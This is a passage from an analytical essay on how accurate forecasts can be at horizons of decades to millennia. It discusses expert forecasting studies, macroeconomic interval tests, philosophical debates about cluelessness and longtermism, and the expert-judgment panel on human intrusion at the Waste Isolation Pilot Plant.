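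Paul Poast objected that governments need to know more than the odds of an event. A government worried about Iran, for example, would want to know whether sanctions would raise or lower those odds. Tetlock and colleagues agreed, and the study can't answer that kind of question.

The results for nuclear weapons also rest on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers during the period, and the first two tested weapons within weeks of each other in 1998. Experts had given Iran a 52% chance of going nuclear over 25 years, and generalists had given it 46%. If Iran had been the only other country to go nuclear, the experts' lead over generalists would have grown slightly. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had done so too, everyone's errors would have risen sharply and the experts' lead in Brier score would have shrunk from 0.03 to 0.02.

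The study also had practical weaknesses. Participants spent about a minute on each country and chose from a scale with steps of ten percentage points. Anyone who thought a chance was closer to zero than to 10% had to answer zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. Rounding to zero hardly affects a Brier score over 25 years, but it would matter a great deal over longer periods, because a 1% risk every 25 years adds up to 33% over a millennium.

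People also tended to raise their estimates too little as the horizon grew. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next five years and the risk stays constant, it has a 41% chance of happening within 25 years. Most of those who gave 10% or more for the first five years gave a lower figure for 25 years than constant risk would imply. Nuclear experts came closest to the constant-risk figure.

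### Economic forecasts tested on past data

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West tested forecasting methods on historical data for ten variables, including income growth, inflation, interest rates and population growth. The data covered about 150 years and between 7 and 18 countries for each variable.

For income growth, they first fitted a model to the years 1871–1918. They used it to compute 68% prediction intervals for average growth in 1919–1928, 1919–1943 and 1919–1968, then checked whether actual growth fell inside. They then moved the starting point forward by a year, refitted the model and made new forecasts, repeating this until the data ended in 2020. The *coverage* is the share of intervals that contained the actual growth, which should be 68% for a well-calibrated model.

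They tested six models. In the simplest, each year's value is an independent draw around a fixed average. In another, a variable drifts back towards its average after a shock, and in a third, the *random walk*, it has no tendency to return. The other three come from Müller and Watson and use only the slow movements in the data.

Lunsford and West sorted the variables into two groups. Growth and inflation seem to return to an average, while interest rates and exchange rates seem to drift without returning to one. The table shows the median coverage for three of the models.

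| Coverage of 68% intervals | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning variables, independent years | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Returning variables, drift back to average | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Wandering variables, independent years | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| Wandering variables, random walk | 70% | 72% | 78% |

The model with independent years did badly because good and bad years come in runs, so they cancel out more slowly than it assumes.

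The better models were reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but Lunsford and West concluded in 2024 that none of the six was at 50 years. Coverage for the random walk at 50 years varied widely between countries and variables, although the median of 78% looks tolerable. A quarter of the series had coverage below 44%, and another quarter had coverage above 89%. The abstract of the 2026 version of *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* repeats the findings for 10 and 25 years but omits the one for 50.

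The 50-year test is also much weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because the 53 forecasts from each country's income data overlap heavily. For example, the spans 1919–1968 and 1920–1969 share 49 of their 50 years, so a model that gets one right will usually get the other right too. The years from 1919 to 2020 have room for ten non-overlapping 10-year spans, four 25-year spans and only two 50-year spans.

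Two tests are too few to judge whether intervals are well calibrated. With perfectly calibrated 68% intervals, two independent outcomes would both fall inside 46% of the time, exactly one would 44% of the time, and neither would 10% of the time. Adding more countries doesn't add as many independent tests, because the same depression and world war affected most of them. The 54% coverage for returning variables suggests that the 50-year intervals were too narrow, but even a perfect model would have produced very uneven results with so few independent tests.

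The good results at 25 years also benefit from hindsight. Lunsford and West decided which variables wander using estimates from the whole century of tests, but a forecaster in 1918 would have had to guess. One of Müller and Watson's models doesn't require that choice. At 25 years, its median coverage was 67% for returning variables but only 39% for wandering ones.

### From 25 years to 500 or 1,000

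Nobody has scored a forecast of human affairs 500 or 1,000 years ahead. Ten separate tests of 500-year forecasts would take 5,000 years of data, and no income records go back that far. So any estimate of accuracy at that range is a projection that holds only if accuracy keeps declining as it has over the past few decades.

Tetlock and colleagues made a projection of this kind by fitting a curve to their Brier scores:

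B(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / α)^−β)

Here t is the horizon in years, and α and β set how fast the error grows. If the curves are extended to 100 years, forecasts about borders would become as bad as always answering 50% shortly after year 50. Nuclear experts would still do much better than that at year 100.

Extending the experts' curve further gives a very imprecise result. A curve through their scores of 0.02 at 5 years and 0.05 at 25 years reaches 0.25 after about 575 years. But the published scores are rounded to two decimal places, and depending on the unrounded scores, the curve could reach 0.25 after anywhere from 200 to 4,400 years.

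The curve also has a problem with its shape, because it eventually climbs to 1, the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong. A person who knows nothing about the subject can score better by always saying 50%.

Some errors should shrink at long horizons. In the study, 23% of the borders changed within 25 years. If that risk stayed constant, 99.5% would change within 500 years, so a forecast that a particular border will have changed by then is almost certain to be right. The fitted curve would instead give a very large error. Forecasting where the new border will run would be far harder. The accuracy of a 500-year forecast therefore depends at least as much on the question as on the horizon.

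Even so, there are reasons to take the record into account. Accuracy declined gradually in the study, and forecasters still had some skill after 25 years on both subjects. Muehlhauser found that accuracy in Tetlock's earlier results fell less between short horizons and those of about five years than he had assumed from other people's descriptions. Tetlock and colleagues also point out that anyone who gives past accuracy no weight must be certain that some sudden break has made it irrelevant. This is a good argument against ignoring the record at 30 or 50 years, but it is weaker at 500, where someone could think a break very likely without being certain of it.

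Some effects are easier to predict over long periods than short ones. Treisman's research found this for the effect of economic development on democracy. Coups and elections can obscure a slow, steady influence over a few years, but it can become clear over several decades.

One reason not to extrapolate from past accuracy to longer horizons is that people may choose easier questions when they forecast further ahead, which would hide some of the decline in accuracy. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* examines forecasts from PredictionBook and Metaculus, two websites where people record predictions. On both, people were more accurate on a given question when its answer was closer. Across different questions, however, those with longer horizons were no less accurate on PredictionBook, and the result for Metaculus was unclear. Tetlock and colleagues largely avoided the problem of question choice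 by asking about the same countries at every horizon. But they deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and they describe the period as placid, so their curve probably makes political forecasting in general look easier than it is.

The world may also change so much that past data stop being relevant. David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt discuss how well anyone can forecast the far future in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an essay written in response, they argue that historical data become less relevant as the forecast horizon grows. Feedback loops, such as those in the carbon cycle, make change uneven, and a model that fits the past closely can miss unprecedented events. Their example is century-long climate projections, which depend on future policies and inventions.

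A forecaster who has projected the spread of solar power in Nigeria thinks such assessments are too pessimistic. The forecaster argues in an essay that machine-learning models can reduce uncertainty by updating as new data arrive, and that local people can supply what the data leave out. In one case, a community rejected a solar project because it distrusted outside organisations, and no data set had recorded that distrust. These suggestions are useful for a forecast to 2035, because the forecaster can find out within a few years where the model went wrong. They help much less with a forecast for 2500, because most of the corrections would come long after anyone had acted on it.

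The countries and weapons named in a forecasting question may no longer exist 500 years later. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years. If modern states last as long on average as the empires in Ciliberti's data, fewer than one in five of today's countries will still exist in 500 years. Being very good at judging whether Pakistan would test a bomb by 2022 doesn't show that a forecaster can judge which states will exist in 2500 or what weapons they will have.

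A good record over 25 years may not help us choose between forecasts for 50 or 100 years. In 1997, Tetlock's participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Experts gave this a 5% chance within 10 years and generalists gave it 13%, so the experts scored better when it didn't happen. But the two groups gave similar estimates for the next 50 years (29% and 30%) and the next 100 years (40% and 42%), so knowing which group had been more accurate makes almost no difference to the forecasts we would use for those periods, which end in 2047 and 2097.

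## Whether the effects of present actions can be predicted

Planners need to know what difference their actions will make to the world in a thousand years, but they rarely need to know what the world will be like then. That difference can be much easier or much harder to predict than the state of the world.

### Effects and outcomes

The effect of an act is the difference between two outcomes, one with the act and one without it. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about each outcome has a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between the two outcomes is ρ. Her uncertainty about the effect is then

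σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

If ρ, the correlation between the outcome with the action and the outcome without it, is 1, everything that raises one outcome raises the other equally, and a planner can know the action's effect exactly without knowing either outcome. If ρ is 0.5, the effect is as uncertain as either outcome. If ρ is 0, the effect is about 1.4 times as uncertain as either outcome.

Compound growth is an easy case, because the proportional effect of an action can be predicted even when the outcome cannot. Suppose a reform makes a country 1% richer today and leaves its growth rate alone. If nobody knows the growth rate, income in a thousand years could be thousands of times above or below the median forecast. But it will still be 1% higher than without the reform, because income grows at the same rate either way. The gain in dollars remains very uncertain, since it is 1% of an unknown amount.

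The effects of an action are hard to predict in a chaotic system such as the weather. A forecaster can say roughly how many days it will rain in Stockholm next July. A bonfire lit there today will change next July's weather, but nobody can say whether it will add rainy days or remove them, because by then the weather with the fire will be unrelated to the weather without it.

Many real effects can be predicted only in part. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin put £1,000 in trust for Boston and the same for Philadelphia, with three-quarters of the money due after 100 years and the rest after 200. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) reports that by 1990 Boston's gift had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. Franklin was right that he could benefit both cities two centuries later. But equal gifts on the same terms grew to amounts that differed by a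 factor of about two, so he could not have predicted the size of the benefit well.

### Cluelessness

Small disturbances change who is conceived, so almost any act eventually changes who exists. The philosopher James Lenman used this in 2000 to argue that we have no idea whether the total consequences of our actions are good or bad. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, and one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*.

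Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many such effects cancel out when we are deciding what to do. Going shopping on Monday instead of Tuesday might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might going on Tuesday, and we have no reason to think that either is more likely to. If an act is certain to save one life and is also equally likely to save or cost a million lives through unforeseeable effects, it saves one life on average.

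Lenman anticipated this reply. He thought the one foreseeable life would be a very weak reason to act, like choosing between two plans for the D-Day landings because one would spare a dog a broken leg. His comparison fairly describes how little we know about the total result. But if we have no other reason to prefer either plan, the dog's leg is still a reason to choose the plan that spares it. Thorstad adds in *The scope of longtermism* that an act can change who lives in the future without much changing how well their lives go.

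Greaves thinks cluelessness is a serious problem when there are real reasons on both sides. Giving out bed nets prevents deaths from malaria, but Thorstad points out that it also affects population size, economic growth and government health spending. More surviving children could mean more workers and inventors, or more pressure on land. Parents who expect their children to survive may also have fewer of them. We have some evidence about each of these effects, but no reliable way to add them up and no reason to think they cancel out.

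A small, certain benefit can settle the choice in the shopping case but not in this one. Suppose reasonable estimates of an act's long-run effect range from 1,000 lives lost to 1,000 lives saved, and we have no reason to favour one estimate over another. If the act also saves one life for certain, the range becomes 999 lost to 1,001 saved, and we still don't know whether the act is good.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the estimates behind long-run decisions are partly arbitrary, but argue that any reasonable estimate still favours some long-run projects. They compare spending on AI safety with bed nets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. For AI safety to save only 0.001 lives per $100, they calculate, one could assume that:

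- only 10¹⁴ people will live in the future, which is their most cautious figure
- the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%
- $1 billion of careful spending would reduce that chance by only a thousandth of a percent of its value

They consider this combination unreasonable. But the calculation assumes that the spending reduces the risk, which someone who is clueless in Greaves's sense may doubt. On this point they say only that it would be too pessimistic to think safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

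### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Greaves and MacAskill also consider what someone in the Middle Ages would have done to improve the distant future. The best option may have been to bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions sooner, but nobody knew that such things were possible. A medieval planner might well have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by force. We could be missing something just as important today.

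They reply that a decision-maker can add a catch-all category, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of", and give it a probability and a value like any other. If the catch-all has probability q and average value U, and the known possibilities have average value K, then

expected value = (1 − q) × K + q × U

Suppose an act saves a net 1,000 lives on average across the known possibilities, and the catch-all for unknown possibilities has a probability of 10%. The act is then worth doing unless it causes a net loss of more than 9,000 lives on average across the unknown possibilities. If the catch-all has a probability of 50%, the threshold falls to 1,000 lives.

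Recent critics accept the formula but ask how anyone could arrive at a value for U. Suppose a donor is deciding whether to fund a scheme to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Its effects over thousands of years might depend mostly on how it changes wars, ecosystems and later technology, in ways that nobody has worked out. She can't simply assume that the unknown effects cancel. Past technologies often had harms that nobody foresaw, which is a reason to make U negative. But people tend to notice the dangers of acting more than the dangers of doing nothing, which suggests that the possibilities she knows about underrepresent the harms of inaction. Her reasons conflict, as they do with bed nets, but here they concern effects that she can't list.

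For shorter horizons, a planner could look at how the unforeseen effects of similar projects turned out, as a health ministry can with vaccination campaigns. Nobody can do this for effects over ten thousand years, because we have no set of completed cases to look at.

One recent proposal, called bracketing, is to set aside the effects about which we are clueless and judge an act by the rest. For bed nets, we would count the child deaths from malaria that they prevent. But people can divide up an act's effects in several ways, and the answer may depend on which way they choose.

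Greaves and MacAskill are right that this kind of ignorance doesn't make a decision irrational, since people have to act on what they know. The medieval planner might have been rational too, but that doesn't mean his plan was likely to improve the distant future. The catch-all doesn't help show that it was, unless he had some evidence about what it contained.

### How long an effect lasts

Tarsney considers cases where we can tell which way an act pushes the world, but its effect may not last. He thinks we are held back mainly by lack of knowledge rather than lack of power. A person who knew the exact chance of every result of every act could write a book of instructions for governments, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it.

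In his model, a charity can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries, which would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. Or it can fund pandemic research, which would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

To estimate how much spending can improve humanity's chance of survival, Tarsney first assumes that if everyone worked only on improving it for a thousand years, it would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers this estimate extremely cautious, and another that he cites implies a figure five million times higher.

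Next he estimates the value of survival. If the Earth continues to support about 6 billion years of healthy life each year, the research adds, on average, 6 billion × 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ = 0.00012 years of healthy life, or about one hour, for each year that its effect lasts.

The effect lasts until the first *nullifying event*, after which the world is the same whatever the charity did. If the research saves humanity in the year 2500 but a war wipes everyone out in 5000, the research makes no difference after the war. The effect would also end if another intelligent species would have evolved after humanity died out in 2500, because from then on the world would have a civilisation with or without the research.

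If such events happen at an average rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), and the average wait for the first one is 1/r years. The model counts these years from about a thousand years from now. In the steady version, people stay on Earth and the benefit is the same every year, so

value of the research = 0.00012 / r

This matches the health programme's 10,000 years of healthy life when r is 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. Tarsney also stops counting after 500 million years, when the Earth may become uninhabitable, but this barely changes the threshold. He calls the threshold extremely demanding because the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth could exceed it by itself.

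In the second version, people start settling other stars a thousand years from now and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people per star. The number of settled stars grows as the cube of time. Adding up t³ × e^(−rt) over all future years gives 6 / r⁴, so while people are spreading through the galaxy, dividing r by 10 makes the research about 10,000 times as valuable.

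| Yearly rate of nullifying events | Average wait | Research ÷ health programme, steady version | Research ÷ health programme, cubic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

With cubic growth, the research matches the health programme when r is 0.0135% a year, or one event every 7,400 years. This threshold isn't very sensitive to the other inputs. For example, Tarsney spreads the galaxy's stars evenly through a huge sphere, though stars near the Sun are packed more than a hundred times as densely. With 100 times as many stars within reach, the break-even rate would be only about 3.2 times as high, because it scales with the fourth root of the number of stars.

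The steady version's threshold depends much more on the inputs. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by 10⁻¹⁰ and the solar system supported 100 times as much healthy life as Earth does now, the research would break even at an r of 0.6% a year, which means an average wait of only 170 years.

The value of r is very uncertain. Tarsney thinks it is below 1% a year, because the most pessimistic academic estimate he knows of puts today's extinction risk at about 0.7% a year. It might be far lower. Part of r is the chance that another civilisation would arrive and replace ours, and plausible estimates of how often civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude. Tarsney keeps r constant over time, although many people expect extinction risk to fall once people live around many stars. He points out that the dangers people worry about most today were mostly unimaginable a century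 ago, so new ones may keep appearing.

The model also applies to other kinds of change, such as a new law. The effect of passing the law ends when someone repeals it or when the same law would have passed anyway. If the yearly chance of repeal is 0.2% and the yearly chance that the law would have passed anyway is 2%, then r is 2.2% and, on average, the effect lasts 45 years while the law itself lasts 500. For this reason, Tarsney suspects that preventing extinction has more lasting effects than reforming institutions, unless the reform leads to lock-in.

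### When the rate itself is uncertain

So far, r has been a single number. Suppose instead that a planner is 99% sure that nullifying events happen at a rate of 0.1% a year and gives a 1% chance to a rate of 0.0001%. The expected duration of her plan's effect is

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 years

The unlikely case contributes 10,000 of those years, or 91%. Yet the effect is more likely than not to end within about 700 years, and has only a 1% chance of lasting as long as the average. Averaging the two rates first would have given her an expected duration of about 1,010 years.

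Present values behave in the same way when the discount rate is uncertain, because the lowest possible rate increasingly determines them at longer horizons. The planner should also give the lower rate more weight the longer no nullifying event occurs. After 10,000 years without one, the probability of the lower rate will have risen from 1% to 99.5%.

With cubic growth, the unlikely case matters even more. On the table's figures, the research is worth about 470,000 times as much as the health programme, and the case she considered 99% likely contributes less than a billionth of that value.

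Tarsney finds that much smaller probabilities are enough to favour the research. If he gives cubic growth a one-in-a-thousand chance and, given cubic growth, an r of 0.0001% or less a one-in-a-thousand chance, the research is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. If he also allows a 1% chance of expansion at 80% of the speed of light, and a one-in-a-million chance that each star supports 10²⁵ happy lives in computers, it is worth at least 160 billion times as much. One reviewer of the paper thought the chance of such speeds or populations might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney considers that overconfident but admits these judgements are partly subjective.

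A plan should not ignore a 1% chance, since people sensibly insure their houses against less likely events. But the planner has no evidence for her 1% comparable to an insurer's data on house fires. If she lowered it to 0.1%, the expected duration would fall from 11,000 years to 2,000. If she kept it at 1% but made the lower rate ten times smaller, the expected duration would rise to about 100,000 years.

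If r is mostly the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe, it is the same for every plan, so a thousand plans that depend on the unlikely case would mostly succeed or fail together. This weakens the common argument for relying on averages, which is that good and bad luck even out over many decisions.

Suppose a plan is worthwhile only if its effect lasts at least 5,000 years. The expected duration is more than twice that, but there is about a 98% chance that the effect will end too soon. A planner could reasonably use the small chance that an effect lasts that long to choose between two plans that require similar resources and do equally well over the first thousand years. That chance is a much weaker reason to accept a large, certain loss today.

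Tarsney suggests measuring this kind of dependence by leaving out more and more of the best and worst outcomes until the decision changes. In the planner's example, leaving out the longest-lasting 1% of outcomes lowers the average to about 1,000 years. In the choice between research and health, the advantage of research might come from outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. With more optimistic assumptions, that probability could be 10⁻⁸ or more. He concludes that the case for the research is strong for people willing to rely on expected value at such odds, and doubtful for others.

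### Noise that grows with the horizon

Tarsney's model allows for effects that disappear. Another approach is to assume that our estimates of effects become less reliable the further ahead the effects are. In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, the economist David Bernard measures how quickly this happens and examines what it implies for distant effects.

The forecaster starts with a *prior*, her belief before she studies a particular project. It is a bell curve centred on zero, because a project picked at random is about as likely to do harm as good. She then gets an estimate of the project's effect t years from now, which equals the true effect plus random noise. Her best guess is the estimate multiplied by

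weight = 1 / (1 + noise variance / prior variance)

If the noise is small, the weight is close to 100% and she mostly believes the estimate. If the noise variance is nine times the prior variance, the weight is 10%, and an estimate of 100 lives saved becomes a best guess of 10.

Bernard used eight randomised trials to find out how fast noise grows. The trials tested projects such as cash grants in Uganda, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya, and researchers had followed the participants for 5 to 20 years. Bernard used a statistical method to predict later results from early ones, then compared the predictions with what happened. Because some effects are harder to predict than others at any distance, he also compared predictions of the same result from different distances. For example, one might predict deworming's effect on income after ten years from two years of data and then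 from six.

In units that put different outcomes on the same scale, the prior variance was 0.054 and the noise variance rose by 0.0009 a year. The weight falls to a half after about 60 years, when the two variances are equal. The table shows how many years it takes to fall much further.

| How noise grows | Weight falls to 10% | Weight falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, steady growth | 561 years | 6,168 years |
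| Upper end of the 95% range | 158 years | 1,735 years |
| Growth speeds up | 68 years | 337 years |
| Growth slows down | 13,276 years | 484,318 years |

The last two rows come from assumed curves, because there was too little data to estimate the shape. The 95% range for the best estimate runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031 a year, so the trials are consistent with noise that doesn't grow at all. Rethink Priorities points out that researchers may choose to follow up projects whose effects they expect to last, which could make distant effects look more predictable than they usually are.

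In the best estimate, the weight eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. If a project's estimated benefit is the same every year, its first thousand years count for about as much as 180 years of certain benefit, and its first million years count for about as much as 600 years. But if the estimated benefit grows as the cube of time, the weighted benefit still grows as the square of time. In Tarsney's model, by contrast, the factor e^(−rt) eventually shrinks faster than the number of settled stars can grow.

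The result also depends on keeping the prior the same at every horizon. If a project could affect many more people in a thousand years than it can today, the prior should be wider for the distant effect. If the prior variance grew as fast as the noise, the weight would never fall. The model seems useful for a cash grant or a school, where effects in a hundred years are probably similar in size to effects today. It is less useful for preventing extinction, where the range of possible effects grows with the number of people who would otherwise not exist.

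### Whether persistence makes effects predictable

Greaves and MacAskill agree that many effects become too uncertain to matter in the long run, but they argue that some don't. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green. Nobody can predict where the wind will push the ball, but once it falls into a hole, it stays there. Someone who can make one hole more likely than another can have a predictable effect without forecasting the ball's path. Their main example of a hole is extinction, and they also mention permanent damage to the climate and AI systems that keep the same goals.

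Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many future lives $100 would save, on average, for three sizes of the future population. They put the chance of extinction from a pandemic in the next century at about 1 in 22,000, and assume that $250 billion would lower it by 1% of its value. For AI, they assume a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and that $1 billion would lower it by the same proportion.

| Lives saved per $100 | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |
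|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid survey from the 1990s to 2012 | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Bed nets save 0.025 lives per $100 in the near term. If only 10¹⁴ people will live in the future, AI safety is the only project still available that does better. It also has the least evidence behind it, and Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide the estimate. The other projects do better than bed nets only if the future population is larger, and the highest population estimate depends on space settlement or conscious computers.

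Thorstad argues that cases like these are rare. He gives three reasons why long-run effects usually count for little when people make decisions.

One argument is that very large long-run effects are very unlikely. If an act's long-run effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of saving more than fifty lives is less than one in a million. The argument also draws on evidence that even enormous shocks can fade. Researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas of Vietnam about 30 years after the American bombing.

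This is good evidence that local economic effects often fade, though a comparison of neighbouring districts may contain too little independent information to detect a lasting difference. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because bombed cities recovered when survivors and people from elsewhere moved in and rebuilt them, and nobody would be left to do that after extinction.

Thorstad's second reason is that possible good and bad effects largely cancel. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed Western history, but it is still hard to say whether the change was for the better. When evidence is this weak, he argues, a forecaster should stay close to the belief she started with, that good and bad effects are equally likely. He supports this with the same formula that Bernard uses.

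The third reason is that people can only choose among options they know about. There may be seventeen children somewhere whose treatment for blindness, on exactly the right days, would greatly improve history. A donor with $5,000 can't find them, so she chooses among half a dozen charities, and probably none of those has a predictable long-run effect larger than its immediate one. Greaves and MacAskill propose paying for research into better options. Thorstad replies that whether this works depends on how likely the research is to find any.

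Thorstad accepts that the asteroid survey may avoid all three problems, because extinction is permanent, astronomers can predict orbits, and the survey was already a known option. Using a cautious figure of 10¹³ future lives, he estimates that the survey cost $7 per life saved. This seems to leave out one of his own inputs, the 1-in-6,000 chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth in a given century. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000 per life, roughly ten times that of bed nets, even if a warning always prevents extinction. The survey would match bed nets in cost per life if there were about 10¹⁴ future lives. Even the best-supported example therefore depends on a forecast of how many people will live in the future.

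He is more doubtful about pandemics and AI. If the risk of extinction is high, preventing one catastrophe may only leave people to die in the next. At a 20% risk per century, humanity would survive for another five centuries on average, and about 50 billion people would live in that time, at 10 billion a century. That population is a two-thousandth of the smallest in the table, and would reduce the figure for AI safety from 100 lives per $100 to 0.05. But if the risk is low, it is harder to find a catastrophe to prevent.

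Attempts to help can also backfire. Thorstad gives the example of donors who put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful about safety. Their allies lost their seats on the company's board in late 2023, and the money may have helped build the kind of system the donors feared. Even asteroid defence has this problem, because a technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also push one towards it.

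The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Greaves and MacAskill make their claim about the most important decisions, such as how a society should spend its money, and Thorstad doesn't deny that long-run effects sometimes matter most. They differ mainly over whether pandemics and AI are more like asteroids or more like Carthage. On Greaves and MacAskill's account, predicting an act's long-run effect requires that the state it influences will last and that we know whether the act makes that state more or less likely. Extinction clearly meets the first condition. For asteroids, a century of orbital mechanics largely meets the second, but for AI the evidence is mostly expert opinion and a few years of mixed results.

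## Nuclear waste: rules that reach ten thousand years and beyond

Nuclear waste regulators can't wait for long-range forecasts to improve. The waste already exists, some of it will stay dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, and leaving it in surface storage is also a choice. Several countries have decided to bury it deep underground, so their regulators have to judge whether a particular site is safe enough.

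The United States buries plutonium-contaminated waste from its weapons programme at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), in a bed of salt about 655 metres below southeastern New Mexico. The plant, run by the Department of Energy (DOE), already holds over 80,000 cubic metres of waste (DOE, 2026). Salt flows slowly under pressure. According to the American Nuclear Society's *EPA approves expanded waste storage at WIPP* (2025), it moves 2 to 4 inches a year, so it will eventually enclose the waste. At that rate it would fill a 16-foot-high room in 50 to 100 years.

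The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much radioactive material may escape in the 10,000 years after WIPP closes. The chance of exceeding a set amount must be below 1 in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times that amount must be below 1 in 1,000. DOE has to show that WIPP meets these limits with a *performance assessment*, a computer model of everything likely to affect the site.

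If nobody disturbs the site, the salt should contain the waste for longer than the standard requires. The main danger is that someone who doesn't know about the waste will drill into it while looking for oil or gas, which are common in the area. So the judgement about safety over 10,000 years depended largely on a forecast of drilling.

### The futures panel

Sandia National Laboratories, which worked on the safety assessment for DOE, asked 16 experts for that forecast in 1990. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes the process. The candidates came from fields such as law, physics, climatology and political science. Sandia put the 16 into four teams, showed them the site and trained them in giving probabilities. They had two months to develop their ideas before they returned and specialists questioned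 them about the odds.

Each team chose its own method. The Boston team started from ways of reaching the waste and worked backwards to the kind of society where each might be used. It also wrote detailed stories, including one about a society that no longer believes in science as we practise it. The Southwest team asked whether the United States would keep control of the site and whether technology would advance, decline or alternate between the two. The Washington A team focused on how much people would take from the earth, and Washington B combined four factors: wealth and technology, government control, climate, and resource prices.

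Washington B's estimate for gas drilling in the first 200 years shows how this worked. The team gave a 70% chance that resource prices would more than double. If nobody stopped the drillers, it put the chance of drilling at 40% with high prices and 20% otherwise:

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 34%

It also gave a 20% chance that the government would fail to control the site effectively, so the chance of drilling there is 0.34 × 0.2 = 6.8%. Most wells would miss the waste, because it covers only about 0.04 square miles. Including the following 300 years, the chance that a gas well hits waste is about 1%.

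The report's summary also gives an expected 0.93 wells per square mile for this team. This is too high because, for the first 200 years, the calculation uses the 80% chance that the government keeps control instead of the 20% chance that it doesn't. The mistake doesn't affect the 1% figure.

| Team | Type of intrusion | Chance within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Oil and gas drilling | 3.7% |
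| Southwest | Drilling and excavation | 6.9% |
| Washington A | Resource exploration and extraction | 20% |
| Washington B | Oil and gas drilling | 1.0% |

The highest estimate is 20 times the lowest, partly because the teams used different categories. Members of the same team could disagree even more. Three people on the Boston team gave drilling rates for waste-injection wells that imply chances of 1%, 29% and 82% of hitting the waste. Hora and colleagues had less confidence in these answers, which they had collected by letter. The Boston team also gave a 49% chance that people would deliberately reopen WIPP to store more waste.

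The teams agreed more about government control of the site. The Southwest team gave the United States a 0.1% chance of controlling it for the whole period. Washington B gave a one-in-three chance of effective control by any government after the first 200 years. Three of the four people on Washington A thought control was very unlikely after 200 years, and the fourth thought it could last for 2,000 years.

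Hora and colleagues did not average the teams' probabilities, because the teams had defined intrusion differently. They thought the most valuable results were perhaps the qualitative ones, such as the variety of ways in which people might reach the waste. *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments* describes a plan to combine the panel's forecasts with estimates of whether warning markers would survive and deter people, which would have produced a drilling rate that changed over time. But in 1996, EPA told DOE to calculate the rate much more simply.

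### Assuming that society stays the same

EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Re-certification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2006) requires DOE to assume that the future will be like the present in every respect except geology, groundwater and climate. DOE must assume that drilling continues at random times and places for 10,000 years, using today's methods. The assumed drilling rate is the average over the past 100 years in the Delaware Basin, the region around the plant. Mining is assumed to have a 1% chance of occurring in each century, which gives a 63% chance that it occurs at least once in 10,000 years. DOE can't rely on guards and fences to keep people out after the first 100 years, and it may ignore any event with less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening in the 10,000 years.

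The result is a projection, and its main advantage is that people can settle the disputes it raises. Anyone can count the wells in the Delaware Basin, and engineers can test how well salt seals a borehole. A licensing hearing could not have decided which of the four teams was right about the year 9000. The rule also prevents an applicant from assuming whichever future best suits its application.

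It made the drilling test harder than the panel's estimates would have. DOE's 1996 application used a rate of 46.8 deep boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. The waste covers about 0.11 square kilometres, so around five boreholes would hit it, whereas the panel doubted that even one would. WIPP still passed, and EPA certified it in 1998.

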